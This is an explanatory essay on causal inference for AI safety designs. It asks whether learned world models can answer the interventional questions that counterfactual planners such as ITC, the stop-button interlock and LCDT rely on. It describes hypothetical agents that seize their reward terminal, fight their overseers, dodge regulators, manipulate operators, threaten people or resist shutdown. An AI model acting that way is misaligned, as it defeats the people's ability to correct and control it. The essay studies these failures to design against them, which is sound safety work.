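# Whether a learned world model can answer the interventional questions of a causal-surgery planner

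## The planner, the learned model and the difference between predicting and intervening

A causal-surgery planner is a design for an AI agent that combines a world model, a trained network that predicts what follows from a situation and an action, with a small handwritten program that training never alters. The program takes a causal model of the agent's surroundings, removes or replaces some of its links, and picks the action that scores best in the edited model, called the planning world. The agent then performs that action in the real world, where the removed links still hold.

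The edit is there to take away a motive. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, describes a company that lets an automated agent deal with its customers and sets it to maximise profit. Mistreated customers sometimes complain to a market regulator, who may fine the company. Given an accurate world model, the agent will learn which customers tend to complain and will reserve expensive, correct service for them, since a fine is one more cost to weigh. If the designers delete the regulator from the model in which the agent plans, sorting customers by their readiness to complain no longer pays. (The fine also stops being a reason to treat anyone well, so the reward has to supply that reason.)

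The same move applies to the agent's human operator. If designers fear that an agent will manipulate the person who approves its work or can stop it, they can make it plan as though its output (any action, message or forecast) had no effect on the operator's input. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) and the online essay *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* each propose a method of this kind.

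All of them need the network to predict what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. A network trained on records instead learns which values tend to occur together while a particular policy is choosing the actions, and this can differ from the effect of an intervention by enough to reverse a decision.

### The world model and the planner

Researchers use the term "world model" for different things. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that in computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes, and in work on language agents it can mean a simulation in text. The sense that matters for a causal-surgery planner is the narrow one from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model in this sense as a learned transition function, which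 gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the action, together with a predictor of the reward.

A world model in this sense makes predictions but does not choose actions. Chu and colleagues exclude the planner, the reward and the discounting of later rewards from their definition, since these only use the model's predictions. A weather emulator can be a good world model with no planner attached. Holtman makes the same distinction in mathematical notation. The agent accumulates a record *o* of past states and actions, and a learning system turns this record into a prediction function *L*, which approximates the true behaviour *S* of the environment. A separate agent definition, a few lines long, then specifies how to build a planning world from *L* and which action to take based on it. An ordinary agent's planning world is the best available projection of the real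 world, whereas the designers of a counterfactual planner deliberately make its planning world different.

Putting the surgery in code outside the network, rather than training the network to plan in the desired way, has two advantages. First, people can read a short program. Deep learning spreads a piece of knowledge such as "the floor is made of wood" across a massive set of opaque numbers, and in 2021 *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* described writing software that could reliably edit those numbers to turn the floor into lava as an open research problem. Holtman instead leaves the network unchanged and wraps it in a causal graph, whose links are visible and easy to cut. A regulator could demand this editing step and audit it. Second, designers don't have to train the decision rule into the network. The planning world omits the link through which the network influences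 the operator, so they need not reward the network for disregarding that influence and then hope it continues to do so in unfamiliar situations.

An auditor who has read every line of the code knows that the agent will take the action with the highest score in the planning world. But the auditor can't get the scores from the code alone. Whether they measure what the designers intended depends on the network and what it predicts.

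### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. The graph represents a set of mechanisms, one for each variable. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which a mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from its direct causes and some unobserved inputs.

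A missing arrow in a causal graph is as much a claim as a drawn one. In a graph where Z points to both A and Y, and A points to Y, Z is a confounder. It influences both the action A and the outcome Y, so it can make them correlate even where the action does nothing. By leaving out all other links, the person who draws this graph also asserts that Y has no influence on A, and that Z is the only thing that affects them both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, discusses this graph in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) and points out that no data on the three variables could refute those assertions, so they have to come from knowledge of the domain.

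Setting A to the value a from outside, written do(A=a), means replacing the mechanism of A with the constant a. Every other mechanism and the distribution of the unobserved inputs stay the same. In the graph, this deletes all the arrows into A and keeps the arrows out of it, so A no longer depends on its former causes but still affects the same variables as before. The probability of Y in the altered graph is the interventional prediction, P(Y | do(A=a)).

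The conditional prediction, P(Y | A=a), leaves the graph intact. To estimate it, one selects the recorded cases in which A happened to equal a and counts how often Y followed. Those cases also include whatever caused A to equal a.

Any planner that compares actions needs the interventional number, even if its designers have not cut any causal links for safety, because it treats its own output as something it can set freely and compares the results of different settings. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, applies this point to models that control robots and other embodied systems. Such a model must predict what would happen if the controller selected a given action, which a predictor fitted to demonstrations does not automatically do.

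### A machine that runs fast or slow

A small example shows how much the two predictions can differ. A factory machine produces goods in batches. Before each batch, the machine is in good (Z=1) or bad (Z=0) condition, each with probability 1/2. The operator chooses a fast or slow speed, and the batch succeeds or fails.

The past policy, the rule by which the factory chose speeds while the records accumulated, relied on a sensor that measured Z. It ran the machine fast with probability 0.9 when the condition was good and with probability 0.1 when it was bad. The factory logged the speed and the outcome of every batch and never logged the sensor reading. For a thousand typical batches the full picture, including the column that the log lacks, is this:

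| Condition (not logged) | Speed | Batches | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | fast | 450 | 0.9 | 405 |
| bad | fast | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| good | slow | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| bad | slow | 450 | 0.6 | 270 |

The log records 420 successes in 500 fast batches, a rate of 0.84, and 310 successes in 500 slow batches, a rate of 0.62. Fast therefore looks much better to someone who sees only the log.

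If somebody sets the speed from outside, without looking at the sensor, the arrow from condition to speed disappears. Half of the batches at either speed then come from a machine in bad condition. A thousand fast batches would give 450 successes from the good half and 150 from the bad half, a rate of 0.60. A thousand slow batches would give 400 from the good half and 300 from the bad half, a rate of 0.70, so the slow speed is better.

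Both calculations average the same success rates over the condition of the machine. They differ only in the weights:

P(Y=1 | A=a) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | A=a, Z=z) · P(Z=z | A=a)

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | A=a, Z=z) · P(Z=z)

For fast batches, the first line is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84, because nine out of ten fast batches in the log came from a machine in good condition. The second line is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The success rate of fast batches in the log is high mostly because the old policy usually ran fast when the machine was in good condition. If the policy had chosen the speed by coin toss, the weights would have been equal and the success rates in the log would have been 0.60 and 0.70.

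A planner that treats the logged success rates as interventional ones will run every batch fast, predicting an 84% success rate but getting 60%. Running every batch slow would give 70%. The old policy, which had access to the sensor, achieved 73% overall, and the best use of the sensor (fast when good, slow when bad) gives 75%. The factory has therefore replaced a nearly optimal policy with the worse of the two constant ones by relying on predictions that match its log perfectly.

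The network's outputs of 0.84 and 0.62 are the exact conditional probabilities, so no other predictions would score better in the long run on new batches from the same factory under the same policy. The network would therefore pass a test on held-out records. More records would only make its estimates of these probabilities more precise, and a larger network would converge on the same two numbers. Yu likewise concludes that greater capacity cannot make up for an unrecorded confounder.

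This is because different causal mechanisms can produce the same log. In a second factory, the machine's condition might have no effect on success, with fast batches succeeding with probability 0.84 and slow ones with probability 0.62, whatever the sensor shows. The old policy still follows the sensor. This factory's log has the same statistics as the first one's, but here running fast raises the success rate by 22 percentage points. Yu proves the general claim with a simpler pair of environments. In both, a demonstrator sets the action A equal to a hidden coin toss Z. The outcome Y copies A in the first environment and Z in the second, so action and outcome agree in every recorded case. If someone sets A to 1, however, Y is always 1 in the first environment but only half the time in the second.

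Checking that a world model's prediction responds when the action in its input changes does not show that the model has the action's effect right. Chu and colleagues make a similar check a condition for a model that agents can plan with. Their "intervention sensitivity" requires that a change of action produce a stable and directionally meaningful change in the predicted future. Switching the input of the factory's network from slow to fast raises its prediction from 0.62 to 0.84 every time. The change is stable but in the wrong direction, and only someone who knows about the sensor, or who has tried setting the speed, can tell.

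The reversal does not depend on the particular numbers. Park and Lee give a starker example, in which physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everybody else. Recovery depends on both age and treatment, but the data omit age. With one choice of the free parameter in their model, 37.5% of recorded patients on the second treatment recover, and none on the first do. If an intervention instead assigned the treatments to patients of all ages, the first would cure 40% and the second 30%. The first treatment is better, but no recorded patient recovers on it because the physicians gave it only to people whom neither treatment would have helped.

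### Seeing, setting and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first concerns seeing, for example how likely success is among recorded batches that ran fast. The second concerns setting, which Pearl calls "doing", for example how likely success is if someone sets the speed to fast. The third concerns counterfactuals, for example whether a particular batch that ran fast and failed would have succeeded if the machine had run slow and everything else had been the same. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), each level contains the ones below it but in general does not reduce to them. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can therefore answer the others too, but information from a lower level does not by itself settle a question at a higher one.

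Besides the gap between seeing and setting, the machine example illustrates a gap between knowing the effects of setting the speed and knowing how a particular batch would have turned out at another speed. Suppose an engineer knows every probability in the example, including the ones the factory never logged, and wants to know whether the fast batch that failed would have succeeded at low speed. The failure lowers the chance that the machine was in good condition from 0.9 to about 0.56. But the success rates don't determine whether the bad luck that spoiled this batch at high speed would also have spoiled it at low speed. Depending on how luck at one speed relates to luck at the other, the probability that the batch would have succeeded at low speed could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.94. Experiments on more batches can't narrow that range, because each batch runs only once. Pearl makes the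 same point about drug trials, where nobody can re-run the experiment on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it.

The first step in building or judging a causal-surgery planner is to write out the exact probability that each of its cuts requires, because the level of that probability limits what could supply it. The next is to establish whether the records and the stated assumptions are enough to determine the answer, and how the past policy, which may be an earlier version of the agent, has distorted the records. Cuts that hold the operator's input fixed, or that sever one path and leave another intact, need separate treatment. Where the records are insufficient, the builder has to collect better data and train the network on them, or find out whether broad pretraining has already supplied what is missing. The network's internal variables then have to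 correspond to the nodes that the planner edits. The last steps are to test the network's answers and to set a rule for choosing an action when the data are consistent with more than one answer.

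## Writing out the questions that each kind of surgery asks

The edit determines which probabilities a causal-surgery planner needs from the network to score an action. A builder can find them by drawing the graph of the real situation, making the cuts, and listing the mechanisms that still lie between the action and the reward. Some edits shorten this list, while others add predictions about situations that the real agent never enters, so the builder can't use the records to detect errors in those predictions.

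### The planner without surgery

A planner that makes no cuts has to know how likely each next state s′ is if it takes action a in state s:

P(s′ | s, do(a))

To look several steps ahead, it multiplies such terms, one per step, and adds up the expected rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

In Pearl's hierarchy, this is a question about setting a variable. Park and Lee list the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner tries actions and observes the rewards, as the typical method for such questions. They list supervised learning, which is how a network fits other people's records, under "seeing".

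Papers use the word "counterfactual" differently. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) uses the same expression, including the do-operator, and calls the capacity to evaluate it "counterfactuality". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the word for the third level of the hierarchy, where both futures must share the same hidden background circumstances. Two simulated futures can each be plausible without sharing those circumstances.

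Holtman uses "counterfactual" in a third sense, in which a counterfactual world is any world made by editing the model of another. In his first example, a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the edited game, the red die has a six on every side. He puts the chance that the edited game gives the higher score at 5/6, which is correct if the green die shows the same number in both games. If the player throws the green die again for the edited game, the chance is 20/27, or about 0.74. But a planner choosing between the games would compare expected scores, which in both cases are 9.5 for the edited game and 7 for the original. For the same reason, most "counterfactual planners" need only interventional predictions, despite the name.

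### Holtman's two diagrams

Holtman draws two diagrams of every agent, and one of them, the learning world diagram, shows the agent in its actual surroundings. The state and action at each step lead to the next state. A separate row of nodes holds the observational record, which gains one entry per step, made up of the old state, the action and the new state. Arrows run from the current state and the record to each action, because the policy uses both.

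The planning world diagram begins at the present state. It replaces the learning world's true dynamics S with the learned function L and adds a reward at every step. Its actions are free choices, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. At every step the agent builds a new planning world, works out the best policy there, and takes that policy's first action in the learning world. An agent that does this without further edits is a "factual planning agent".

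In the learning world diagram, only the state and the record can influence the choice of action, and the learner has access to both. The diagram therefore assumes that there is no unrecorded confounder. The factory log described earlier violates this assumption because it omits the machine's condition, which is part of the state. Holtman does extend his framework to agents with limited sensors, which estimate the present state from what they observe.

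The most important assumption is "reasonable learning". A learning system is reasonable if, from some time onwards, L ≈ S with probability 1. Here ≈ means "good enough" by a standard that depends on the application, such as a minimum score on a benchmark that compares L with S. A perfect learner would reach L = S, which Holtman considers generally impossible in a complex environment. Since S gives the environment's response to any action in any state, L ≈ S means that the network's interventional predictions are good enough. Counterfactual planning assumes this condition and leaves it to the learning system to meet it.

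Holtman shows how demanding the condition is by weakening it to compare L with S only on the cases in the record. A lookup table that stores which state followed each recorded state would then score perfectly while ignoring the action. The learner must therefore rely on something besides the record, and Holtman suggests a preference for compact functions. He expects this to be enough in most cases if the record is large, especially if it includes random actions.

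The random actions matter more than the compactness. In the factory, the most compact function that fits the log makes success depend on speed alone. That function is wrong, but a planner that preferred simplicity would choose it. Running a few hundred batches at randomly chosen speeds would reveal the error.

### A terminal for changing the reward function

Holtman's main example is an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function when they find a mistake in it. He splits the state into I, the digital input signal that reaches the agent's processor, and X, which is everything else, including the terminal's physical parts and the people who type on it. The learner then produces two functions, one that predicts the next I and one that predicts the next X.

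The factual version, ITF, scores each step with whatever reward function the terminal supplies at that step. Suppose that this is initially a function that counts new paperclips, and that the agent has two possible actions:

- It can make paperclips. This yields 10 now and leaves the terminal alone, so the next reward is at most 10.
- It can use its actuators to enter a new reward function that always returns 10^10000. This yields 0 now and 10^10000 at the next step.

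ITF chooses to take over the terminal. Holtman adds that it would start a fight with the people guarding the terminal even if it predicted only a 1% chance of winning.

The counterfactual version, ITC, plans in an edited graph. The arrow into the reward at step 1 now starts at I₀, the terminal signal at the moment of planning, instead of at the signal of step 1, and so does every other arrow through which a later signal could affect a reward. Holtman also deletes the arrows from the terminal signal to the agent's actions. In this graph, entering the huge reward function still changes the later signal, but the paperclip-counting function scores every step. Both actions therefore have the same effect on the next reward, and making paperclips is ahead by 10.

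The two parts of the edit have different effects, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies them separately. In what it calls "current-RF optimization", the agent scores future states with its present reward function. This changes the objective from Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), where Θ_t is the reward function at time t and k is the present. This change alone doesn't make an agent accept correction, since the agent may foresee that a new reward function would make its later self pursue other goals.

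A small grid world shows the difference. The designers want the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also walk to a tile that changes the function directly. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that evaluates the future with its current function, but expects later functions to guide its later actions, avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tile, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Deleting the arrows from the terminal to the agent's actions makes ITC plan in this last way.

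What ITC needs from the network is therefore

P(x′ | x, do(a))

with the present reward function scoring each transition from x to x′. If the signal can affect the rest of the world by some route other than the agent's actions, the planner needs P(x′ | x, do(a), do(I = i₀)) instead. In neither case does it need a prediction of how the signal will change. Holtman gives a compact version of the design that omits the record of past signals and all later terminal nodes. The function that predicts the signal could be badly wrong, and ITC would choose the same actions.

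His definition of indifference turns this into a general check. The agent is indifferent to a node in the planning world if the expected score stays the same whatever probability distribution replaces the node's mechanism. A builder can also use the definition to find predictions that need no testing because the planner's choice doesn't depend on them. A node downstream of a decision meets the definition if no directed path in the graph runs from a decision through that node to a reward.

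The terminal's physical parts remain on such a path, so an agent indifferent to the signal may still take the terminal apart and turn the metal into paperclips. Holtman proposes placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearer supply of spare parts and scrap. This works only if the function for the rest of the world correctly predicts that the nearer supply is easier to use.

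That function also has to predict how people behave in the planning world, where they can type in a new reward function but the agent carries on with the old one. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the people in such a world end up physically attacking the agent because their terminal doesn't work. The real agent then plans for a conflict that its real operators have no reason to start, since their terminal does work.

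### Acting on after the stop button

The safety interlock agent, SI, has a mode that is either "go" or "stop". In "go" it follows its planned policy, and in "stop" it always takes a null action. It switches to "stop" if somebody presses the button, a time limit passes, or its expected score in its own planning world rises above a ceiling. Holtman includes the ceiling to protect against a sudden growth in the agent's power.

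None of this appears in the planning world, which is the same one the factual planning agent uses. There, pressing the button changes only the button's state, and the agent keeps acting. A press therefore does not directly reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has no direct reason to spend resources preventing one. The expression is again P(s′ | s, do(a)), but the planner now evaluates it for actions other than the null action in states where someone has pressed the button.

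The real agent's records contain almost no cases of it making paperclips after a press, except perhaps at the moment of the press itself. In the records, the agent does nothing after a press and paperclip production ends. A network can fit these records perfectly by learning that production ends after a press, whatever the agent does. If the planner uses this network to evaluate a plan to keep making paperclips after a press, the network will predict zero paperclips. The planner then again has a reason to prevent the press, which is the motive the design was meant to remove, even though the planner's code is correct.

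Holtman describes a learned function that would go wrong in a similar way. The function contains a model of the agent's own processor, and in the planning world that model drives the actuators instead of the planner's action. The full condition L ≈ S excludes such a function because it compares predictions for every action in every state, but a comparison limited to the record might not exclude it.

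Even an accurate network could give the agent an indirect reason to control the button. An agent that wants paperclips might consider forcing people to help by threatening them. If the network models people well, it may predict that threats work better once the agent has blocked access to the button. The ceiling on the expected score might catch such a plan, but the planner also computes that score from the network's predictions, so the ceiling is a weaker safeguard if the network underestimates the agent's prospects.

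### Cutting the link to other agents

ITC and SI change what the agent's own program does in the planning world, whereas Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT) changes how other agents behave there. LCDT derives from causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best causal consequences. Before applying that rule, an LCDT agent cuts the last link on every path from its decision to any other agent's decision, and to its own future decisions. It therefore plans as though neither other agents nor its future self would react to what it does.

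Take a single operator, whose input I depends on the agent's output A, and an outcome Y that depends on both. Without surgery the planner needs

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_i P(I=i | do(a)) · P(Y | do(a), I=i)

The cut removes the dependence of I on a. In its place *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* puts a fixed distribution P0, which the agent gets by averaging the operator's likely responses over a prior on its own decision. The planning world then draws the operator's input from P0 regardless of the output, and the expression becomes

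Σ_i P0(i) · P(Y | do(a), do(i))

The operator's input has moved from something that the planner observes to something that it sets. This matters whenever the operator's reasons for a decision also bear on the outcome and so act as confounders, as when an operator approves overhauls mostly for machines in good order. (If the edit leaves the operator's other reasons in place, P0 varies with them, and the planner has to work out the sum for each case and average the results.)

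Suppose the agent has an hour before the operator decides on an overhaul. It can prepare the parts, after which the operator approves with probability 0.5, or write a persuasive memo, after which the operator approves with probability 0.9. An approved overhaul succeeds with probability 0.8 if the parts are ready and 0.6 if they aren't. Without approval the machine recovers by itself with probability 0.2.

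| Agent's hour | Chance of success without surgery | Score in the LCDT planning world |
|---|---|---|
| preparing parts | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| writing the memo | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 |

The third column assumes a prior that gives the two actions equal weight, so the chance of approval under P0 is 0.7. An ordinary planner writes the memo and an LCDT planner prepares the parts. The real chance of success is 0.50, so the score of 0.62 is not a forecast. The exact value of P0 doesn't matter here, because preparing scores higher for any chance of approval above zero. But if preparing parts for an overhaul that never happens lowered the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.1, preparing would score higher only if the chance of approval under P0 were above one third. The choice of prior could then determine the action.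 In a comment on the essay, Holtman points out that it doesn't specify whether the prior may take earlier events into account, and he treats this as a setting that designers can tune.

The formula also shows a limitation of LCDT. If the agent can affect the outcome only through the operator, P(Y | do(a), do(i)) is the same for every a, and all actions tie. According to the essay, such an agent cannot even ask a human to open a door. LCDT is intended mainly for imitation, where the agent earns a reward for matching what some person or system would do. In the simplest example, a human picks one of two options with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, and the agent should pick the more likely one. The agent's choice has no effect on the human's, so there is no causal link to cut. The planner needs only the probabilities of the human's choice, and a network trained on records of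 such choices can supply those without any causal knowledge.

### The order of drawing and cutting

Holtman's comment translates LCDT into the terms of his own diagrams, where B is the accurate causal model of the agent and its surroundings. Cutting the links turns B into a less accurate model, C, which serves as the planning world. People may write B by hand, a network may learn it, or the two methods may be combined. Holtman also says it is difficult to tell which nodes are decisions by agents, because one node of a learned model may represent vases, conveyor belts and people together.

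According to the same discussion in the essay, the agent first extracts a causal graph of the task, including probabilities, from its world model. It then makes the cuts and from that point on uses only the graph, so it no longer has access to anything in the world model that would reveal the cuts as unreal. The network has to supply the separate mechanisms, which the planner's program recombines, but it never has to represent a world in which people ignore the agent.

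Because of this order, two graphs can agree on every prediction about the real world and still give different planning worlds after the same cut. A critic in the comments considers an agent that could delete itself to free up memory. If the graph has an arrow straight from the deletion to the available memory, the deletion looks useful. But if the path instead runs through the memory that the agent's future self will occupy, and the program counts that self as an agent, the cut removes the benefit. Even perfect interventional predictions about the real world would not be enough to choose between these two graphs.

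The recombined mechanisms may also be inconsistent with one another. The same critic imagines an agent that can either remark on the weather or burn someone's kite. Before the cut, the agent assigns a probability of one third to each of three responses: the person moves the kite left, moves it right or gesticulates angrily. After the cut, it keeps these probabilities even when it considers burning the kite, so it assigns a probability of two thirds to the person steering a kite that no longer exists. Holtman replies that the calculation will still run. The person in the planning world will mime flying a kite, and the model will return a score. But the score may be meaningless, because the edit can push the model's functions far outside their training conditions. One defender of LCDT accepts the incoherence on the grounds that it arises only when the agent decides and doesn't affect its learning.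 That protects the agent's knowledge of the real world, but neither that knowledge nor any experiment could provide a value for the outcome of steering a burnt kite.

Holtman considers the planning worlds of his own designs more coherent because they change only the software on the agent's processor and leave the physical world as it is. Someone could in principle build the agent in SI's planning world, press its button and watch it carry on, but nobody could build some of the combinations that LCDT requires.

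### Unread answers and single paths

LCDT breaks the last link in the chain from the agent to a person's decision, while an oracle whose answer goes unread breaks the first. An oracle is a system that answers questions about the future, and if it is rewarded for being right, it may phrase its answers to be self-fulfilling. In Holtman's version, the people in the planning world see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers, and the oracle picks the answer that best describes what happens then. It needs a single distribution, P(Y | s, do(blank screen)), and compares all possible answers with it. However, the real oracle always displays an answer, so its records contain no blank screens unless the designers sometimes erase an answer on purpose.

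Some designers want to sever one path and keep the others. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) want an agent to ignore the effects of its actions that pass through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences. They score an action a by the expected value of U(a, Z_ā), where U is the total reward and Z_ā is what the delicate part would have been under a default action ā. This score is a counterfactual because it involves two different actions in the same case. As a practical approximation, they replace Z_ā with a value that doesn't depend on the agent's action, such as its present value, which reduces the requirement to setting two variables at once. They include current-RF optimization among the methods that do this.

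The table compares the designs. "Ordinary records" are logs of the agent, or of an earlier version, at work while nobody experiments with it.

| Design | What the planner sets | What it holds fixed | Level in Pearl's hierarchy | Does the combination occur in ordinary records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery, including ITF | its actions | nothing | setting | yes, for actions that the past policy sometimes took in similar states |
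| ITC | its actions | the reward function, at its present value | setting | yes, until people enter a new reward function and the real agent changes course |
| SI | its actions, including those after a press of the button | its mode, at "go" | setting | not after a press, since the real agent then takes only the null action |
| LCDT | its present action and the decisions of other agents | the distribution P0 over those decisions | setting, for several variables at once | only if the other agents sometimes respond to that action with those decisions |
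| LCDT as a pure imitator | its present action, which has no effect on the choice it imitates | nothing | seeing | yes |
| Oracle with an unread answer | a blank screen | the blank screen, whatever the answer | setting | no, unless designers sometimes erase answers |
| Surgery on a single path | action a on the paths it keeps, default action ā on the path it severs | the background circumstances of the case | counterfactual | no, since the agent takes only one of the two actions in any one case |

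## Deciding whether the recorded data determine the answer

Most of the questions in the table contain a do-operator, but ordinary records cover only what happened under the past policy. A builder therefore has to find out whether the interventional probabilities can be computed from ordinary conditional probabilities.

A question is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded data determine its answer. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines this by comparing pairs of causal models that have the same graph and produce the same distribution over the recorded variables, with a positive probability for every combination of values. The two models in every such pair must give the same answer, so a single pair with different answers makes the question unidentifiable. The two factories described earlier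 are such a pair, because they have identical logs but different best speeds. (They share a graph if the arrow from the machine's condition to success allows for an effect of zero.)

The definition assumes the distribution of the records is known exactly, so collecting more records of the same kind can't make a question identifiable. Identifiability also depends on the graph, so a question may be identifiable from the same log under one graph but not under another.

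### Drawing the graph and removing the do-operator

The builder first draws the causal graph, including variables that the log omits. By convention, a dashed double-headed arrow between two recorded variables stands for an unrecorded common cause, and leaving it out asserts that there is none. The builder then writes the question with its do-operators and tries to rewrite it until none remain. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for this:

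- Drop an observation that adds no information about the outcome.
- Replace do(z) with the plain observation z where setting and seeing z have the same bearing on the outcome.
- Drop do(z) where setting z has no effect on the outcome.

Each rule applies only if certain variables are independent in a copy of the graph with some arrows deleted. To replace do(a) with a, for example, the builder deletes the arrows out of A and checks whether A and Y are still connected, given the other variables in the expression. Any remaining connection must come from something other than A's effect on Y, such as a common cause.

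### Three conditions that make setting equal to seeing

A planner usually asks for P(Y | h, do(a)), where h is the recorded history at the moment of choice. The simplest rewriting just deletes the do-operator. Yu lists three conditions that together justify this, using Y(a) for the outcome that would occur if someone set the action to a:

- **Consistency.** In cases where the action was a, the recorded outcome is Y(a).
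- **No hidden confounding given the history.** Among cases with the same h, Y(a) is independent of the action that the past policy took. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.
- **Coverage.** P(a | h) > 0 for every history and action that the planner asks about.

The derivation takes three lines:

P(Y=y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a)=y | h)

= P(Y(a)=y | h, A=a), because there is no hidden confounding

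= P(Y=y | h, A=a), by consistency

Coverage ensures that the last expression exists, since nobody can condition on an event that never happens.

Consistency can fail if a label in the log covers several different actions. Suppose the operators who ran the machine fast also turned up the coolant, and the log records only "fast". A planner that sets the speed to fast without turning up the coolant is then taking an action that isn't in the log.

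Coverage is the only one of the three conditions that can be checked from the records alone. The safety interlock agent's question about making paperclips after the stop button is pressed clearly fails this condition, because the real agent never makes paperclips after a press. Checking the other two conditions requires knowing how the records were produced.

### Averaging over a recorded confounder

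Sometimes the planner wants the effect of an action averaged over a variable Z that it won't observe when it acts. The back-door formula gives this average:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) · P(z)

This formula gave 0.60 for fast and 0.70 for slow in the machine example. Bareinboim and colleagues derive it with the do-calculus. They split the question by the value of Z, which gives Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) · P(z | do(a)). Setting the speed doesn't change the machine's condition, so P(z | do(a)) becomes P(z). For a machine in a given condition, the only link between speed and success is the effect of speed, so P(y | do(a), z) becomes P(y | a, z).

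The formula is valid if Z contains no variable that the action affects and if Z blocks every "back-door" path, meaning every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action.

Giving the network every recorded variable does not always meet the second requirement, because an extra variable can create confounding. Suppose an alarm sounds either because the night crew has set it to be oversensitive or because a tool is worn. The night crew prefers the fast speed, a worn tool lowers the chance of success, and the log omits both crew and wear. Speed and wear are unrelated overall, so the plain success rates at each speed are correct. Among batches with an alarm, however, those run at the fast speed are more likely to come from the night crew, whose alarm setting explains the alarm and makes a worn tool less likely. A network that conditions on the alarm will therefore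 overrate the fast speed in those batches.

### Going through an intermediate variable

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The front-door formula can identify an effect despite a hidden confounder if the log includes an intermediate variable M that carries the whole effect of the action:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) · Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) · P(a′)

In a different machine, speed affects success only by heating the tool. The past policy follows the unlogged sensor as before, so it chooses the fast speed with probability 0.9 when the machine is in good condition and 0.1 when it is in bad condition. The tool gets hot with probability 0.8 at the fast speed and 0.2 at the slow one, whatever the machine's condition. When the machine is in good condition, a batch succeeds with probability 0.8 if the tool is hot and 0.9 if it is cool. When the machine is in bad condition, these probabilities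 are 0.4 and 0.7.

The log, which contains only speed, heat and success, shows these success rates:

| Tool | Fast batches | Slow batches | Average, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| cool | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The weights are equal because half of all logged batches ran at each speed. The last column is the effect of heat with the confounding removed, since speed blocks the only path by which the machine's condition could be linked to heat. Weighting its values by the chances of heat and no heat at each speed gives 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64 for fast and 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.76 for slow. These are the true interventional probabilities, although nobody logged the sensor. The raw success rates in the log, about 0.78 for fast and 0.66 for slow, again favour the wrong speed.

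If speed also affected success through vibration, or if worn machines ran hotter, the formula would give a wrong answer without warning. The formula also requires both hot and cool batches at each speed, so the action must not fully determine the intermediate variable.

### Plans with several steps

A planner that looks several steps ahead faces a further difficulty. In the records, what is observed between actions is both an effect of earlier actions and a cause of later ones. Pearl and Robins (1995), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, illustrate this with AIDS patients who receive two doses of bactrim, a drug that prevents a kind of pneumonia. The physician chooses the second dose, x₂, after checking whether pneumonia, Z, has occurred since the first dose, x₁. Pneumonia doesn't itself affect survival, because doctors can treat it,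 but it indicates the patient's immune status, which does. Nobody recorded immune status or the earlier history of pneumonia that guided the first dose.

An analyst who wants to know the effect of two fixed doses can't ignore Z, since it reflects immune status and influenced the second dose. But the back-door average with weights P(z) is wrong too, because the first dose changes how often pneumonia occurs. The solution is to let the weights depend on the first dose:

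P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | z, x₁, x₂) · P(z | x₁)

This is a case of Robins's g-formula. For n actions a₁ to a_n, with z_k the observations that the analyst uses before action k, it reads:

P(y | do(a₁), …, do(a_n)) = Σ P(y | z₁, …, z_n, a₁, …, a_n) · Π_k P(z_k | z₁, …, z_{k−1}, a₁, …, a_{k−1})

The sum runs over all sequences of observations. A world model computes it by simulation, repeatedly drawing the next observation given the history and inserting the planned action in place of the past policy's choice. This works if, at every step, the observations so far block the remaining back-door paths from that step's action to the outcome. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) extends the approach to plans whose later actions depend on what the agent observes, using the same identification algorithms.

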